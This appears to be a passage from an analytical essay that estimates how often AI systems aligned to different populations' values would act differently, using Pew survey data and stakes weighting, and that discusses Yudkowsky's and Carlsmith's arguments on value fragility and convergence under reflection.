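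The table combines these figures with assumptions about use and with the assumption that divorce, the nine-act average and abortion are typical of all contested questions.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that touch contested morals (assumed) | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Share of those where a different verdict changes the action (assumed) | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| Chance of opposed majorities (calculated from Pew) | 15% | 26% | 42% |
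| **Divergence, majority rule** | **0.04%** | **0.65%** | **6.7%** |
| Chance of different verdicts under the spread rule (rough estimate from Pew) | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| **Divergence, spread rule** | **0.08%** | **1.0%** | **8.0%** |
| Divergence under the spread rule within one country | 0.06% | 0.8% | 5.9% |
| **Divergence, both systems following the same user** | **0%** | **0%** | **0%** |

The low value for contested tasks is close to the share of conversations in which people seek guidance on ethics or spirituality. The middle value is a little below the share in which they seek any personal guidance. The high value is almost half of all conversations that require interpretation, which allows for moral questions implicit in requests about work, health or family.

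In the middle case, two majority systems would act differently about once in 150 tasks. The high estimate is about 180 times the low one, mostly because of the assumptions about use, which differ by a factor of 64 between the two estimates. The chance of opposed majorities differs by a factor of less than 3. Better data on what people ask, and on when a moral verdict changes the response, would therefore improve the estimate more than another values survey would.

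The result is similar for American political parties. Most Republicans and most Democrats take opposite sides on three of the same nine acts, which makes divergence about 0.8% under the middle assumptions. Even if the majorities of two populations disagreed on every contested question, divergence would be only 2.5% under the middle assumptions, but 16% under the high ones.

These percentages are per task, and an agent may make many decisions in one session. If each of 100 decisions independently had a 0.65% chance of differing, 48% of sessions would contain at least one difference. But decisions within a session are far from independent, because a session about caring for an elderly parent may raise many moral questions and one about a database may raise none.

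Systems also differ for reasons unrelated to the populations they serve. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* placed about 310,000 conversations on scales such as deference to the user against caution about risks. On that scale, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 were 0.38 standard deviations apart after adjusting for task, topic and the values users expressed. This gap implies that their conversations would overlap by about 85%, the same as two typical countries' answers to a survey question with a between-country share of 10%. Claude also showed more warmth in Hindi and Arabic and more rigour in English and Russian.

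### Rare cases with high stakes

Counting tasks treats a decision about life support like a decision about the tone of an email. To allow for stakes, each kind of task needs another weight, sₖ, for how much a wrong action would matter:

expected stakes of divergence = Σ wₖdₖsₖ

In the middle case, majority systems would act differently on 650 of every 100,000 tasks. Suppose that 640 of these have stakes of one unit each, and that the other ten concern whether to continue a patient's life support and have stakes of 1,000 units each. Those ten would make up 1.5% of the differences but 94% of the stakes. The numbers are invented, but they show how a very small divergence could still be serious.

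AI systems serving different populations would plausibly act differently in disputes over abortion, blasphemy, end-of-life care and war. A system that moderates a national forum may have to decide whether to delete a joke about a prophet, and its decision could put someone in danger. A system that advises a government on a military strike may face only a few such decisions, and none of them would appear in data about consumer chatbots.

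According to Anthropic, Stanford University researchers found that over half of the Claude conversations they studied involved delegating consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Most such work isn't morally contested. A contract, for example, can be consequential without anyone disagreeing about its ethics. But the finding suggests that when moral disputes do arise, they will often involve consequential work.

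Small differences could also add up across many users. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) raises this possibility for decisions such as how much to donate. But in that study, neither AI nor human advice changed what people did when real incentives were involved. A system that only gives advice may therefore have less effect than one that acts on a person's behalf.

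There is no neutral way to weight differences by their stakes. A devout person may consider blasphemy one of the gravest wrongs, while a secular person may think punishing blasphemy is far worse than committing it. Two populations could therefore agree on how often their systems would act differently and still disagree about how much those differences mattered.

### Small differences and powerful systems

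The estimates so far concern ordinary tasks. A system powerful enough to reshape a whole society would choose among options nobody has faced, and small differences in values might have much larger effects there.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future shaped by an AI that lacked just one important human value could lose nearly all its worth. For example, an AI that shared every human value except the dislike of boredom might repeat a single excellent experience forever. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith pointed out in *An even deeper atheism* (2024) that the same reasoning seems to apply to people. Other people's values differ slightly from one's own, so a future they optimised very hard might also be nearly worthless.

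Suppose population A gives personal freedom a weight of 60% and family closeness 40%, while population B does the reverse. When one option offers more of both goods, A and B choose it. Now suppose a system serving A can divide 100 units of resources between the two goods.

If every unit of a good is worth as much as the last, A's system spends everything on freedom. B values that result at 40, two-thirds of the 60 that B's own best choice would give. If each extra unit is worth less than the one before, B loses much less. With logarithmic values, A's system spends 60 units on freedom and 40 on family, which B would find as good as spending 92 of the 100 units B's own way. But if B considers a life without family worthless and A's system still spends everything on freedom, the result is worth nothing to B.

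The weights for A and B are the same in all three versions. The versions differ in how much people value more of something they already have, and in whether they regard any good as indispensable. Values surveys measure how important people consider family or freedom, which gives at best a rough idea of the weights. They don't measure how people would value a world with a thousand times more freedom and no families.

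Trolley problems give some evidence that agreement can disappear when a case changes. Populations that mostly agree about diverting the trolley can disagree about pushing a man in front of it, with most people in favour in some populations and most against in others. But the choice in both cases is between one death and five, so they provide little evidence about choices that would transform a civilisation.

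### Whether reflection would bring values together

The opposing view is that people's values would converge if they could think about them properly. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The system would predict those wishes, act where they agreed, and hold back where they did not. The proposal therefore relies on substantial convergence but not complete agreement.

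One reason to expect convergence is that some moral disagreements rest on factual mistakes that better information would correct. Yudkowsky has also argued that human minds share the same basic design. A complex mental ability depends on many genes working together, and it can evolve only if nearly everyone already has most of them. People in every society therefore reason with much the same emotions.

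People can share a design and still reach different conclusions, just as everyone is born able to learn a language but people learn different ones. Two people who both care about loyalty and honesty might reflect for years and still rank them differently. The order in which they encountered the arguments could matter, since accepting one principle early can make a later objection seem weaker. Reflection could even reveal new disagreements, because people who agree in practice may never have considered the cases where their principles conflict.

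Partial convergence might not be enough if Carlsmith's concern is justified. Suppose reflection removed 90% of the difference between two populations' values. The remaining 10% could still matter enormously if a powerful system maximised only one population's values. It would matter much less if both populations valued compromise, or if each extra unit of what they wanted was worth less to them than the last.

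Present data are not enough to settle which of these views is right. Surveys record what people think now, with limited information and ordinary choices in mind. Countries have moved apart on divorce and homosexuality since 1981, but this does not rule out convergence, because they may be moving in the same direction at different speeds. The experiments on basic disagreement found that some differences persist when people agree that nobody was harmed, but did not test what the same people would think after years of informed discussion. Data on AI use are limited in a similar way, because they cover systems that mostly answer questions and carry out tasks that a person has chosen.

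Researchers could test smaller versions of both claims by checking whether differences between populations in mild cases predict differences in harsher ones, and whether those differences shrink after months of well-informed discussion. They would still have to extrapolate a long way from even a clear result to the cases that worry Carlsmith, because no participant has lived in a world that a powerful system had optimised for someone else's values.
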